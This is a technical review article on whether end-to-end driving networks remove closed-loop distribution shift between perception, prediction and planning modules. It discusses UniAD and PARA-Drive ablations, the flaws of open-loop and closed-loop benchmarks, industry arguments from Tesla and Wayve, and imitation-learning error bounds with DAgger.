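# Do End-to-End Driving Networks Remove or Worsen Closed-Loop Shift Between Modules?

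## How a driving stack is built and how its own actions change its inputs

A driving stack is the software that turns a self-driving car's sensor readings into steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second. Engineers have traditionally built it with separate parts for finding nearby objects and lanes, forecasting where other road users will go, choosing a path and making the car follow it. Many researchers now replace these parts, or the data passed between them, with a single neural network that runs from the sensors to the planned path, an approach called end-to-end driving.

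End-to-end training is meant partly to fix an old weakness of separate modules, which learn from one kind of data but receive another once the car is on the road. Researchers disagree about whether it removes this mismatch. The mismatch includes two different faults, which need different remedies.

### What the modules hand to each other

The car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles, ran on about thirty software modules in six layers (Tampuu, Matiisen et al., *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, 2020). *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz et al., 2026) still describes modular architecture as predominant, with neural networks increasingly used inside the individual modules. Modular systems handle perception, prediction, planning and control, roughly in that order.

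When a cyclist is riding ahead of the car, perception reads the cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) and reports the cyclist as a three-dimensional box with a position, size, heading and track number. The track number links the box to the same cyclist's boxes in earlier frames. Lane lines come from perception or a stored map. Prediction takes the lanes and the cyclist's positions over the last few seconds and returns one or more future trajectories. Planning takes the route and the trajectories of everyone nearby and returns the car's own path as a series of waypoints. Control compares that path with the car's actual motion and sets the steering and throttle.

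A module interface is the data that one part of the stack passes to the next. In a modular stack, engineers train the parts separately and a person can read every interface. A major practical advantage of this design is that engineers can trace faults. If the car brakes for no apparent reason, someone can look at the bounding boxes, find a pedestrian that wasn't there, and send the problem to the perception team.

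Any information the interface leaves out is lost to every later module. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a ball rolling into a residential street, which suggests that a child may follow. The planner can slow down for the ball only if the designers included balls among the objects perception detects. They also describe a hidden car at night that can be noticed only by its headlights reflecting off other objects, which a list of bounding boxes would not include. Boxes also tend to lose the detector's uncertainty, so a doubtful detection and a sure one can look the same to the planner.

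A subtler problem is that the modules learn different objectives from different data. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, point out that detection aims at average precision over all objects, while planning aims at safety and comfort. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, observe that prediction benchmarks usually assume perfect perception. A prediction module can therefore score better on a benchmark without improving the car it goes into.

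### Three designs

One alternative to the modular stack is an end-to-end network that keeps internal modules for tracking, mapping, forecasting and planning but connects them with learned features, which are vectors of numbers that get their meaning from training rather than from a written definition. UniAD, presented by Hu, Yang and colleagues in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023), is the usual example. Such a network can still output detected cars and lane lines for a human to inspect, but the plan need not depend on these decoded outputs.

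The remaining design drops the internal modules and maps sensor data directly to a path or to steering. It is the oldest form of neural driving. In 1988, ALVINN steered using a camera, a laser range finder and a very small network. Chen and colleagues note that networks that output steering directly can produce jerky manoeuvres and adapt to one vehicle's dynamics, while networks that output waypoints need a separate controller to follow them. Waypoints have become the common choice.

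An intermediate design between the modular stack and the end-to-end network uses one shared network to extract features from the images and a separate head for each task. Hu and colleagues say several companies' products use this design.

People use "end-to-end" for more than one of these designs. Chen and colleagues reserve it for fully differentiable programs that turn raw sensor data into a plan or control commands, meaning that training can trace an error in the plan back through every layer and adjust each one. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that whether a system has internal structure does not settle whether it is end-to-end. A system can be trained as one piece and still expose occupancy maps and lane layouts, and a system that looks modular can pass the planner's errors back into perception. What one module passes to the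 next is therefore a separate property from whether the planning error adjusts the modules upstream of the planner. Joint training refers only to the second.

### The loop and its two shifts

Let $s$ be the true state of the world: the car's position, heading and speed, the road, and everybody on it. One cycle of driving then goes

$$o = O(s), \qquad z = f(o), \qquad a = g(z), \qquad s' = P(s, a).$$

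The sensors turn the state into an observation $o$, such as a set of camera images. The upstream modules $f$ turn $o$ into an interface value $z$, which is a list of boxes in a modular stack and a bundle of learned features in an end-to-end network. A network without internal modules has no obvious $z$, but the symbols still apply if it is cut at any layer. The planner $g$ turns $z$ into an action $a$, usually a path. Then $P$, which includes the controller, the tyres and the reactions of other drivers, produces the next state $s'$. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2025) describes the same loop with probabilities instead of functions, since neither sensors nor other drivers are deterministic. The simpler version is enough to show the problem. The action $a$ changes $s'$, which changes the next $o$, so the planner's output helps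 determine its own next input.

Most driving networks train without this loop. They learn by behaviour cloning, which means copying recorded expert driving frame by frame. Every $s$ comes from a log, and the network's $a$ affects only the training error.

Interface shift happens when a module receives upstream outputs unlike those it trained on, because the upstream module makes errors or has been changed. Suppose the cyclist passes behind a parked van for half a second and reappears with a new track number. A prediction module trained on hand-checked tracks without gaps must then predict the cyclist's next few seconds from a single position, because the new track has no history.

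Xu, Chambon and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Motion Forecasting with Real-World Perception Inputs*, measured this on recorded drives. They took AgentFormer, a forecasting model trained on accurate, human-made maps, and swapped in the map that a perception network had drawn from camera images. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and counts a forecast as right when the road user's present position is within 2 metres and the predicted end point within 4 metres of the truth. AgentFormer scored 0.388 with the true map, 0.057 with an empty one and 0.034 with the predicted one. A roughly correct map was worse than none! After further training on the predicted maps the score rose to 0.361, against 0.289 for a model given the same extra training on empty maps. Most of the lost score was therefore recoverable, so the predicted map can't have been mostly useless. The model had simply never learned to read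 it. (Xu and colleagues do warn that such retraining does not close the gap so easily in general, and the errors of detectors and trackers are harder to repair than those of maps.)

State shift happens when the car's own actions bring it into positions and scenes that its training data did not cover. It does not depend on what one module passes to another. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of an expert who always drives near the middle of the lane, so the recordings never show a recovery from the edge. A network that has drifted half a metre to the right then receives a view it has no example for, even if its cameras and perception work perfectly. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) therefore starts from the premise that low error on held-out recordings is necessary but not sufficient for good driving. Small errors can also compound over time, which has its own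 theory.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how an end-to-end model called garage plans its way through junctions in a simulator that rebuilds real streets from driving logs. When garage planned from the positions the human driver had occupied, the point two seconds ahead on its plan fell outside a one-metre corridor around the human path on 2–3% of frames. When garage drove the same junctions from its own states, that happened on 12% of frames. Some of the increase is presumably displacement, since a car that has already drifted begins its next plan closer to the corridor's edge.

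Both shifts end up in the same place. Call $d_0$ the distribution of states in the recorded drives and $d_\pi$ the distribution of states the car reaches when it drives itself. Call $h_0(s)$ the interface value that the planner received in training for state $s$ (a hand-drawn box, perhaps) and $h(s) = f(O(s))$ the value that the deployed upstream modules produce. Now pick any set $B$ of interface values, say "the car is more than half a metre from the lane centre". The change in how often the planner receives such a value is

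$$\Pr_{d_\pi}[h \in B] - \Pr_{d_0}[h_0 \in B] = \underbrace{\Pr_{d_0}[h \in B] - \Pr_{d_0}[h_0 \in B]}_{\text{interface shift}} + \underbrace{\Pr_{d_\pi}[h \in B] - \Pr_{d_0}[h \in B]}_{\text{state shift}}.$$

The equation is an identity, since the term $\Pr_{d_0}[h \in B]$ cancels. The planner is exposed only to the left-hand side. Suppose values in $B$ appeared on 1% of training frames and appear on 6% of frames on the road. Perception may be misplacing the lane line while the car sits in the middle of the lane, or perception may be right and the car may have drifted. The planner receives the same number in either case, but it should hold the wheel still in the first and steer back in the second. If it gets this wrong and the car drives badly, an engineer can learn even less about the cause from the driving than from $z$, because the driving is one step further removed from it.

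The two shifts also cause each other. If perception puts the lane centre 20 centimetres too far left, the planner steers left and the car moves off centre. The cameras then see the road from an angle that was rare in perception's training data, so its next estimate is likely to be worse. The equation above counts these extra errors as state shift, because the deployed $h$ appears in both halves of that term. Decomposing the difference in the other order would count them as interface shift, which is also valid.

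An experimenter can separate the shift in states from the shift in the interface value $z$ by holding one of them fixed. Xu and colleagues kept the recorded states and changed only the interface value. The opposite experiment trains a privileged planner on the simulator's true scene state and lets it drive on that state, so that only the states it encounters can shift. Both experiments need a true value for $z$, which exists when $z$ is a box but not when it is a learned feature.

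### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Open-loop testing runs a model on recorded drives and compares its plans with what the human driver did. The next frame comes from the recording, whatever the model planned. In closed-loop testing, the car acts on the model's plan, and its actions affect what it observes next. This testing takes place on a real road or, far more often, in a simulator.

The standard open-loop measure is distance from the recorded path. Average displacement error is the mean distance between the planned position $p_t$ and the recorded position $p^*_t$ over $T$ future moments, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \lVert p_t - p^*_t \rVert$. Final displacement error is the distance at the last moment. Testers usually add a collision rate, the share of plans that would run into another road user's recorded position. The other road users follow their recordings, so they cannot brake or swerve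 in response to the plan.

These measures are easy to run, repeatable and based on real sensor data, but they can penalise sensible driving. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a car could reasonably merge into a turning lane now or a little later, but the test penalises whichever option the human driver didn't choose. Guan and colleagues describe a worse defect, which is that a network can score well by extrapolating its own speed and heading while making little use of its cameras. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that, whatever the metric, a test in which actions have no consequences cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other drivers or recovery. Open-loop testing fixes the states at $d_0$, so state shift is zero by construction.

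Open-loop scores still give some information about closed-loop driving. The *DriveE2E* benchmark (2025) tested five end-to-end models both ways on varied traffic. The model with the largest path error also drove worst in closed loop, while two others did well in both tests.

The best-known closed-loop measure is the driving score of the leaderboard run by CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* multiply the percentage of the route completed, $R$, by an infraction penalty

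$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j},$$

where $n_j$ counts the infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ weighs them: 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for another vehicle, 0.6 for a static object, 0.4 for running a red light, 0.25 for a stop sign. A car that finishes 80% of its route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light gets $80 / 2.1$, or about 38 out of 100. The leaderboard then averages over routes.

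In earlier versions of the formula, the penalty shrank exponentially with infractions. CARLA changed it because entrants had found that they could raise their scores by stopping early. For a car that commits infractions at a steady rate $k$ per unit of route, the old score behaves like $R e^{-kR}$, which peaks at $R = 1/k$ and then falls. The new score behaves like $R/(1+kR)$, which keeps rising as the car drives farther. Scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

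NAVSIM, currently the main benchmark for comparing end-to-end models, falls between the two kinds of test. The model makes a four-second plan from one logged frame, and a simple simulation scores the plan on measures such as collisions and progress. The simulation produces no new images, and other drivers don't react. In the second version, the model also plans from views rendered near where the human driver was four seconds later. Gao and colleagues point out that every state is still at or very near one the human driver reached, and that the model's errors never take it anywhere else.

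A fall from a good open-loop result to a bad closed-loop one is therefore evidence that something depends on the loop, but it does not show what. Lin and colleagues first checked whether their simulator caused the fall by comparing three networks' path errors on real images and on images rendered from a reconstruction of the same scenes. The errors on the two sets were very close. When UniAD then drove on its own, its error grew much larger as the time horizon lengthened. They name two causes. One is state shift, which they call "observation mismatch". The other is that a network trained to minimise distance from a human path has had no feedback about crashes or progress.

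Shift between modules may also occur at the handover from planning to control. Classical controllers expect a smooth, feasible path, but *Beyond Planning* (2026) argues that end-to-end planners supply neither, since their plans jump in speed and disagree from one moment to the next. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) similarly criticizes displacement error for scoring waypoints one by one and missing the accelerations between them. Joint training of perception and planning does not extend to this interface.

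Closed-loop scores can also mislead. HUGSIM, a simulator built from real driving logs, inserts extra vehicles into most of its scenarios, and some are designed to steer into the car being tested. When Gao and colleagues replayed the recorded human drive, which cannot react to these vehicles, it scored 0.88 without them and 0.15 with them.

### What is in dispute

Joint training reduces interface shift. When $f$ and $g$ learn together on the same frames, the planner trains on the values that the upstream modules produce, so $h_0$ and $h$ are the same function and the interface term in the equation nearly vanishes on recorded states. A small term remains because $f$ fits its training frames better than fresh ones, and the term grows again if somebody later updates $f$ alone. This argument does not cover $d_\pi$, because the frames still come from human drives. The dispute is over whether a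 planner that has learned to work with imperfect features copes better, no better or worse when the car strays into states that no expert visited, and whether an engineer who can no longer read $z$ has another way to tell which shift is under way, or that there is one at all.

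## The view that joint training absorbs the coupling between modules

Supporters of joint training accept that perception will always make mistakes. They claim that a planner handles those mistakes better if it was trained on them, and that training the modules separately prevents this. Many research groups hold this view, as do some companies now putting self-driving cars on public roads.

### What goes wrong when modules learn apart

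*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists compounding errors, information bottlenecks, handcrafted filters and mismatched task objectives as the usual complaints about modular stacks.

A detector gives every possible object a confidence score, and a filter discards objects below a threshold so that the car doesn't brake for shadows. Suppose the threshold is 0.4 and a pedestrian in a dark coat scores 0.35. The planner then receives no sign of the pedestrian, just as if the detector had found nothing. In *PARA-Drive*, Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues name this thresholding as a common way for modular stacks to lose information.

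The mistake then spreads to prediction, which has no pedestrian to forecast, and so to the planner, which has no reason to slow down. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) argues that no one has yet shown a practical way to stop errors accumulating between the stages of a modular pipeline while keeping it fast enough for a moving car. The paper grants that a modular stack makes faults easier to trace and lets engineers upgrade one module at a time.

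The mismatch of objectives isn't confined to perception. A prediction module, as Guan and colleagues note, may produce futures that the planner can't use.

Joint training is supposed to have several benefits, but the one that bears on interface shift is that the planner can learn to compensate for perception's consistent errors. Suppose perception overestimates the distance to the car ahead by 10%. A planner trained on true distances has learned to start braking at 40 metres. On the road it brakes when perception's estimate is 40 metres, but the car is really about 36 metres away. Suppose the planner is instead trained on perception's own output, paired with what a human driver did on the same frames. The human began braking at a true 40 metres, when perception's estimate was 44, so the planner learns to brake at an estimated 44 and corrects for the bias without anyone having to identify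 it.

In general, a planner that minimises its squared distance from the recorded driving will, with enough data and capacity, approach

$$g^*(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_0}\big[\,a^*(s) \;\big|\; f(O(s)) = z\,\big],$$

where $a^*(s)$ is the human driver's action in state $s$ and the other symbols are as before. For each interface value $z$, the planner outputs the average of what humans did in all the recorded states that perception turned into that value. Any regular error in $f$ is already inside the condition, so the planner allows for it. It allows for unreliability too. If a certain faint blob turns out to be a pedestrian only one time in five, the planner learns a milder response to it.

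This much doesn't need joint training. Engineers could freeze perception and train the planner on its output. But then two states with the same $z$ must get the same action, and if perception gives the same value for a child behind a van and for an empty pavement, no planner can tell them apart. Joint training also passes the planning error $L$ back into the weights $\theta_f$ of the upstream modules:

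$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_f} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_f}.$$

Perception then learns to separate the states in which human drivers behave differently, which addresses the complaint about objectives. Neither effect changes the $d_0$ in the formula for $g^*$. If perception overestimates by 10% when the car is in the middle of the lane and by 25% when it is at the edge, a planner trained on human driving learns to correct for the 10% error.

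### The case from Tesla and Wayve

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads AI at Tesla, has made this argument for production cars. In a conference talk, *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025), he said that Tesla's cars now run a single network from camera images to the next action, without explicit perception of vehicles or road boundaries. He called the interface between perception and planning "very ill-defined" and lossy, and said that carrying uncertainty through a modular system is really hard. In a post on X, which qwagrox reproduces in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, he contrasted this interface with an end-to-end network in which gradients, the corrections that training passes backwards, flow all the way through.

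He came closest to the point about error patterns in *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (June 2026), where he said that perception, prediction and planning are tightly coupled and that "errors in one thing should be understood by the other". He granted that boundaries between modules are nice for developers and make debugging easier, but he thinks they put a low limit on how well the car can drive.

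Elluswamy's other main argument concerns the planner's objective. One of his videos shows a Tesla moving into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle when it detects no oncoming traffic. An engineer writing the objective by hand would have to set one penalty for driving through the puddle and another for using the oncoming lane, and the right penalties change from street to street. Tesla prefers to learn them from human driving. This is a good reason to use a learned planner, but a learned planner could just as well take boxes as input, so the argument has little bearing on the interface.

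Elluswamy also acknowledges drawbacks to the approach. He estimates that thirty seconds of video from seven cameras amounts to about two billion tokens (the small units of data that a network processes), which the network must reduce to two, one for steering and one for acceleration. With so much input, it can learn false causes, such as braking because tree branches are shaking. A narrow interface, such as a list of boxes, would leave out the branches, but it would also discard useful detail. Tesla instead relies on the volume and variety of data from its customers' cars to teach the network to ignore distractions. In the 2025 talk, he added that a network trained on a lot of recorded driving can look amazing in open loop without driving well.

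Alex Kendall, the chief executive of Wayve, which sells driving software to carmakers, makes a similar case in *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview. He says that established developers now use deep learning inside each component but still keep "a lot of hand interfaces" between them. He thinks that combining a rule-based stack with a learned one often gives "the worst of both worlds" or just adds cost. In response to the complaint that nobody can interpret end-to-end networks, he says that tools for understanding them have improved a lot, and that it is naive to expect to trace each action of a complex intelligent machine to one line of code.

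Elluswamy and Kendall support their claims with their cars' performance in new places. Elluswamy says Tesla's software drove in China before the company had any Chinese training data, and Kendall says Wayve gave journalists rides in Tokyo four months after first driving there. Neither company has compared these results with those of a modular stack trained on the same data, so they could be due to the data, the size of the network or the joint training. Support for joint training extends beyond companies that favor purely end-to-end systems. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo found such systems unable to meet its safety bar, yet Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is also trained end to end but keeps explicit representations of objects and road elements.

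### How UniAD works

Most published evidence comes from research systems, especially UniAD, which Hu and colleagues designed so that every module would support planning.

UniAD takes images from six cameras. An image network extracts features from them, and an encoder called BEVFormer merges the features into a bird's-eye view, a grid of 200 by 200 cells centred on the car. Each cell is about half a metre wide and holds 256 learned numbers.

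The later modules read this grid with queries, which are also vectors of 256 numbers. In an operation called attention, a module compares a query with the entries of some source, such as the grid cells, and updates the query with a weighted mix of the entries that match best. The tracking module starts with 900 queries for detecting new objects. A query that detects an object becomes a track query, which the module uses to follow that object from frame to frame. Another query, the ego query, represents the car itself. A mapping module uses another 300 queries for lanes, dividers and crossings, and one for the drivable area.

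In the motion module, each tracked object's query attends to the other objects, the map queries and the part of the grid around the object's likely destination. The module then forecasts six possible six-second trajectories for each object. The ego query passes through the same steps, so it picks up information about how the car and its neighbours affect each other. An occupancy module forecasts which grid cells each tracked object will fill over the next two seconds.

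The planner combines the ego query with a navigation command (left, right or straight on), attends to the bird's-eye grid directly and outputs six waypoints covering three seconds. The modules therefore mostly pass queries to each other, although the motion module also receives each object's estimated position.

One more step runs only when the trained network is in use. Starting from the planned path $\hat\tau$ and the forecast occupancy grid $\hat O^t$ at each moment $t$, an optimiser looks for a corrected path

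$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \; \lambda_{\text{coord}} \lVert \tau - \hat\tau \rVert^2 + \lambda_{\text{obs}} \sum_t D(\tau_t, \hat O^t),$$

where $D$ grows as a waypoint comes closer to an occupied cell. Hu and colleagues set the weights to 1 for staying near the original plan and 5 for avoiding obstacles. This is a hand-written rule that reads a decoded output, much like a piece of a modular stack, and no part of the network trains with it switched on.

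Hu and colleagues train UniAD in two stages, which they found more stable than one. They load weights from a BEVFormer already trained for detection, train tracking and mapping for 6 epochs (passes through the data), then train all the modules together for 20. To save memory, they freeze the image network throughout and the bird's-eye encoder during the 20 epochs. The planning error can therefore adjust the modules between the bird's-eye grid and the planner, but not the encoder that produces the grid, even though the planner reads the grid directly. UniAD does not have the gradients Elluswamy describes, which flow all the way through the network.

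One part of the training does directly address perception errors. If the tracker places a car half a metre to the left of its true position, a forecast that starts there and must immediately match the recorded path has to swerve in a way no car can. Hu and colleagues replace each target with a smooth path that a car could follow from the wrong starting point. The forecasts' average final error fell by 8.4%, from 1.096 to 1.004 metres.

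UniAD also has a small shift between its tracker and its motion module. In training, it carries a track over to the next frame only if the predicted box overlaps the object's true box by at least half. On the road, true boxes aren't available, so UniAD keeps a track according to its own confidence score. Tracks can also last longer on the road than in the five-frame sequences used for training. The motion module therefore receives a somewhat different selection of tracks from the one it learned on, even though it trained jointly with the tracker. Hu and colleagues don't measure how much this matters.

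### The nuScenes ablation

An ablation removes parts of a system to find out what each contributes. Hu and colleagues ran theirs on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city drives. They scored the plans by path error and collision rate, the usual open-loop measures, averaged over three seconds.

| What Hu and colleagues trained | Path error (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, with separate heads on shared features | 1.154 | 0.941 |
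| Planner alone | 1.131 | 0.773 |
| Tracking, mapping, motion and planner, connected | 1.014 | 0.717 |
| All modules, connected | 1.004 | 0.430 |

The complete network collides less than half as often as the version with separate heads, and its path error is 13% lower. Hu and colleagues conclude that safe planning requires both motion forecasting and occupancy.

Tracking, mapping and motion account for most of the improvement in path error, but they barely change the collision rate. The collision rate drops sharply, from 0.717% to 0.430%, when the occupancy module is added, and this module also supplies the grid for the hand-written correction. In a separate test of the planner, Hu and colleagues found that adding this correction cut the collision rate from 0.73% to 0.53% and raised the path error from 1.07 to 1.15 metres, averaged over the one-, two- and three-second marks. Some of UniAD's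 safety therefore probably comes from a rule applied to an explicit output, which is the sort of thing joint training was meant to replace.

A bigger gap is that no row of the table is a modular stack. The version with separate heads shares one set of features among all tasks, and the planner-only version is an end-to-end network with no intermediate tasks. The ablation compares three ways of building a single network. It can't tell us whether any of them beats modules that engineers trained separately and then joined with care, and the comparison that bears on interface shift would need a modular planner trained on its own perception's real output. (The ablation runs were also short, at 8 epochs instead of 20.)

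From the smallest to the largest of UniAD's three sizes, the tracking score (higher is better) rises from 0.241 to 0.359 to 0.409, while the collision rate falls from 0.32% to 0.31% to 0.29% and the path error hardly changes. Supporters of joint training can argue that the planner has learned to tolerate poor tracking, but the planner may instead make little use of tracking. The open-loop results fit both explanations equally well.

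The test itself has faults, which Weng and colleagues found when they ran recorded human paths through UniAD's scoring. The human drivers hit nobody, but their paths got a collision rate of 0.38%. The scoring drew the car as a box that never turns, on a grid of half-metre cells, so a car rounding a corner could "hit" a vehicle next to it. With a box that turns and cells a fifth of the width, the human rate dropped to zero. The scoring also ignored pedestrians, and once Weng and colleagues counted them, UniAD's own rate went from 0.08% to 0.40%. (The human 0.38% is not a floor under the models' scores, because the scoring leaves out frames on which the human path itself collides.)

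On the repaired test, Weng and colleagues ran AD-MLP, a network that uses no cameras and extrapolates from the car's own recent motion. It had a lower path error than UniAD (0.56 against 0.83 metres) and a lower collision rate (0.20% against 0.40%). In most nuScenes frames the car is driving straight, so camera input hardly helps. On the 686 frames where the car turns or changes lanes, AD-MLP's collision rate was 0.94% and UniAD's was 0.15%. UniAD's perception clearly helps, but averaging the score over all frames mostly hides the benefit.

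### Plans that survive a missed vehicle

In a Q&A, CVPR's *Insights into Top Paper Nominee* (2023), the UniAD team said that the planner could still produce reasonable plans when the upstream modules failed to detect a critical vehicle. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with two consecutive frames at a junction. The tracker misses a distant, fast-approaching car in the first frame and finds it in the second. In both frames, it misses a stationary car that is giving way. The planner's attention map is still bright at both cars.

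The design explains how this can happen. The planner reads the bird's-eye grid directly, and a vehicle can leave a trace there even if no track query has picked it up. In a modular stack that passes only boxes between modules, the planner receives no information about a missed car. This contrast directly illustrates the claim that joint training softens upstream errors.

This evidence is still one hand-picked scene, and attention shows what the planner attended to, which isn't necessarily what changed the plan. A stronger test would erase the missed car from the camera images and see whether the path moves. The benefit is also partial, because UniAD builds its occupancy grid object by object from the tracked vehicles, so the hand-written correction can't steer around a car that the tracker missed. From the tracker through the occupancy grid to the correction, the error accumulates just as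 it does in a modular stack.

The example is also a problem for anyone who relies on the decoded outputs. If a car missing from the list of detected objects can affect the plan, then the list does not determine the plan, and a car on the list might have no effect on it either. These recorded frames can't show whether UniAD avoids the vehicles it does detect when it drives in closed loop.

### What later designs kept and dropped

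PARA-Drive started from UniAD and removed its internal connections one at a time. On the repaired test, UniAD had a collision rate of 0.40% and a path error of 0.83 metres. The collision rate fell to 0.30% without the link that carries map queries to the motion module, and to 0.16% without the occupancy correction. With both removed, the collision rate was 0.13% and the path error was 0.53 metres.

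Weng and colleagues attribute their finding about the map link to noisy map queries. This counts against the strong form of the joint-training view. The motion module had trained together with those queries, and if joint training reliably taught a module to cope with upstream errors, the module should at worst have learned to ignore them. The planner never trained with the correction, and Weng and colleagues found that the correction produced zigzag paths near groups of objects and couldn't guarantee avoiding a collision. Hu and colleagues had found that the same correction reduced collisions. The two teams scored collisions differently, which may fully explain the disagreement, but the correction's value remains in doubt.

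Weng and colleagues then removed the remaining links between modules. In the final version of PARA-Drive, mapping, motion, occupancy and planning run in parallel, and the planner takes no input from the other three. It reads the bird's-eye grid, the navigation command and, optionally, the car's own motion. The other tasks still matter in training. Leaving out occupancy raised the planner's collision rate from 0.20% to 0.64%, and leaving out motion raised it to 0.60%. They contribute by shaping the shared grid, and the car can switch them off after training, which makes PARA-Drive almost three times as fast as UniAD.

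PARA-Drive seems to contradict UniAD's ablation, in which separate heads on shared features did worst. The difference may come from UniAD's frozen encoder. The grid no longer changes during UniAD's long training stage, so a mapping or motion head that runs in parallel with the planner has almost no way to improve it. PARA-Drive trains the grid on all the tasks together.

Weng and colleagues also tested the complaint about lost information by giving the planner only the motion module's results, without the grid. When the results were passed as boxes, the collision rate was 0.97% and the path error was 1.10 metres. When they were passed as queries, these fell to 0.14% and 0.54 metres, about as good as with the grid. Both versions were trained jointly, so the difference comes from how much information the interface can pass on. These results, like UniAD's, are all open loop.

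Among other successors, VAD replaced UniAD's dense grids of the scene with vectors, according to Guan and colleagues, and World4Drive uses no human labels for perception. *MOJITO* (2026) argues against any one-way step from perception to planning, because the compression discards detail that the planner might need, and connects the sensor data directly to a planner that generates paths. This is close to the design that Hu and colleagues rejected as too weak on safety guarantees and interpretability. Wang and colleagues describe a more cautious trend, in which developers train perception separately on large datasets and train only prediction and planning together. This keeps perception's output readable but leaves the interface between perception and prediction exposed to the shift between modules.

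*Perception in Plan* (2025) is closer to UniAD's aims. It argues that networks now extract features from images reliably enough, and that the main difficulty is the interface between those features and the planner. Its model, VeteranAD, uses candidate paths to query the scene features while it forms the plan. VeteranAD beat earlier methods on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark, but completed relatively few of the test drives successfully. The paper attributes this to a weakness shared by end-to-end networks trained by imitation, and suggests adding reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from the consequences of its own actions.

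## The view that the car still drives itself into unfamiliar states

Critics of the claim that joint training solves closed-loop shift point out that a human was driving in every frame the network learns from, but the car must later drive in states it reaches by itself. This is true whether the network has separate modules, learned features or no internal structure.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, trace the first report of this problem to 1989 and Pomerleau, the developer of the early driving network ALVINN. NVIDIA's engineers faced it again with DAVE-2, a network that turned images from one front camera directly into steering. According to *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), a car whose network has trained only on human driving will "slowly drift off the road". The engineers therefore added images that showed the car shifted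 sideways or turned away from the road's direction, with steering that led back. Some of these images came from two extra cameras, to the left and right of the main one. DAVE-2 had no separate perception and planning modules, so a mismatch between modules can't explain the drift.

### How one mistake can spoil the rest of a drive

Ross and Bagnell (2010) put a bound on the damage in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Divide a drive into $T$ steps and charge the car a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, for instance 1 whenever it is outside its lane. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost when the policy $\pi$ drives, and $J(\pi^*)$ the expert's total. A policy here is the whole chain from state to action, so in the earlier notation $\pi(s) = g(f(O(s)))$. If behaviour cloning produces a policy that disagrees with the expert on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states the expert visits,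 then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

Until its first mistake, the car is in states the expert would also have reached, so on average the chance of making that first mistake at a given step is at most $\varepsilon$. After the mistake, the car may be in a state that no recording covers. In the worst case, it keeps making mistakes and incurs the maximum loss of 1 at every remaining step, of which there are at most $T$. Summing over the $T$ steps at which the first mistake could happen gives an expected added loss of at most $T^2\varepsilon$.

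At ten decisions a second, $T = 100$ steps is ten seconds of driving. Suppose the car disagrees with the expert on one recorded frame in a thousand, so $\varepsilon = 0.001$. The bound $T^2\varepsilon$ then allows up to 10 extra steps outside the lane, a tenth of the drive. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the figure would be $T\varepsilon = 0.1$. Doubling the drive to 200 steps raises the first figure to 40 and the second to 0.2. At 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds, $T^2\varepsilon$ equals $T$, so the bound allows the car to spend the whole drive outside the lane.

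This bound is a worst case, and most mistakes on a real road are small and do no harm. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the bound is tight. On some problems a cloned policy's extra cost does grow with the square of $T$, so removing the square requires further assumptions.

Joint training affects the bound only through $\varepsilon$. If separately trained modules disagree with the expert on 0.2% of recorded frames and a jointly trained network on 0.1%, the worst case over 100 steps falls from 20 to 10. That is a real gain, but the worst case still grows with the square of the drive's length. The bound also assumes the worst about what a network does in unfamiliar states. Learned features might extrapolate well there, or they might fail in ways that a list of boxes would not.

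### Training on the learner's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). A policy first trains on recordings of an expert driving. Then the policy drives, and the expert supplies the action they would have taken in each state the policy reaches. A new policy trains on these corrections and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. The training data gradually comes to include more of the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to.

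With enough rounds, one of the resulting policies satisfies

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon + O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ stands for a constant that does not grow with $T$. The recovery factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert drives from then on. Leaving the constant aside, the example above now gives $0.1u$ in place of 10. If an expert could undo any mistake within about five steps, $u$ would be around 5 and the extra cost about 0.5. If a single mistake can put the car in a ditch for the rest of the drive, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the extra cost is back to 10.

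The comparison slightly favours DAgger because $\varepsilon$ means different things in the two bounds. For behaviour cloning it is the error rate on the expert's states, but for DAgger it is the error rate on the states that the learner's successive policies reached. An error rate of 0.001 is harder to achieve on those states because they include skids and bad angles.

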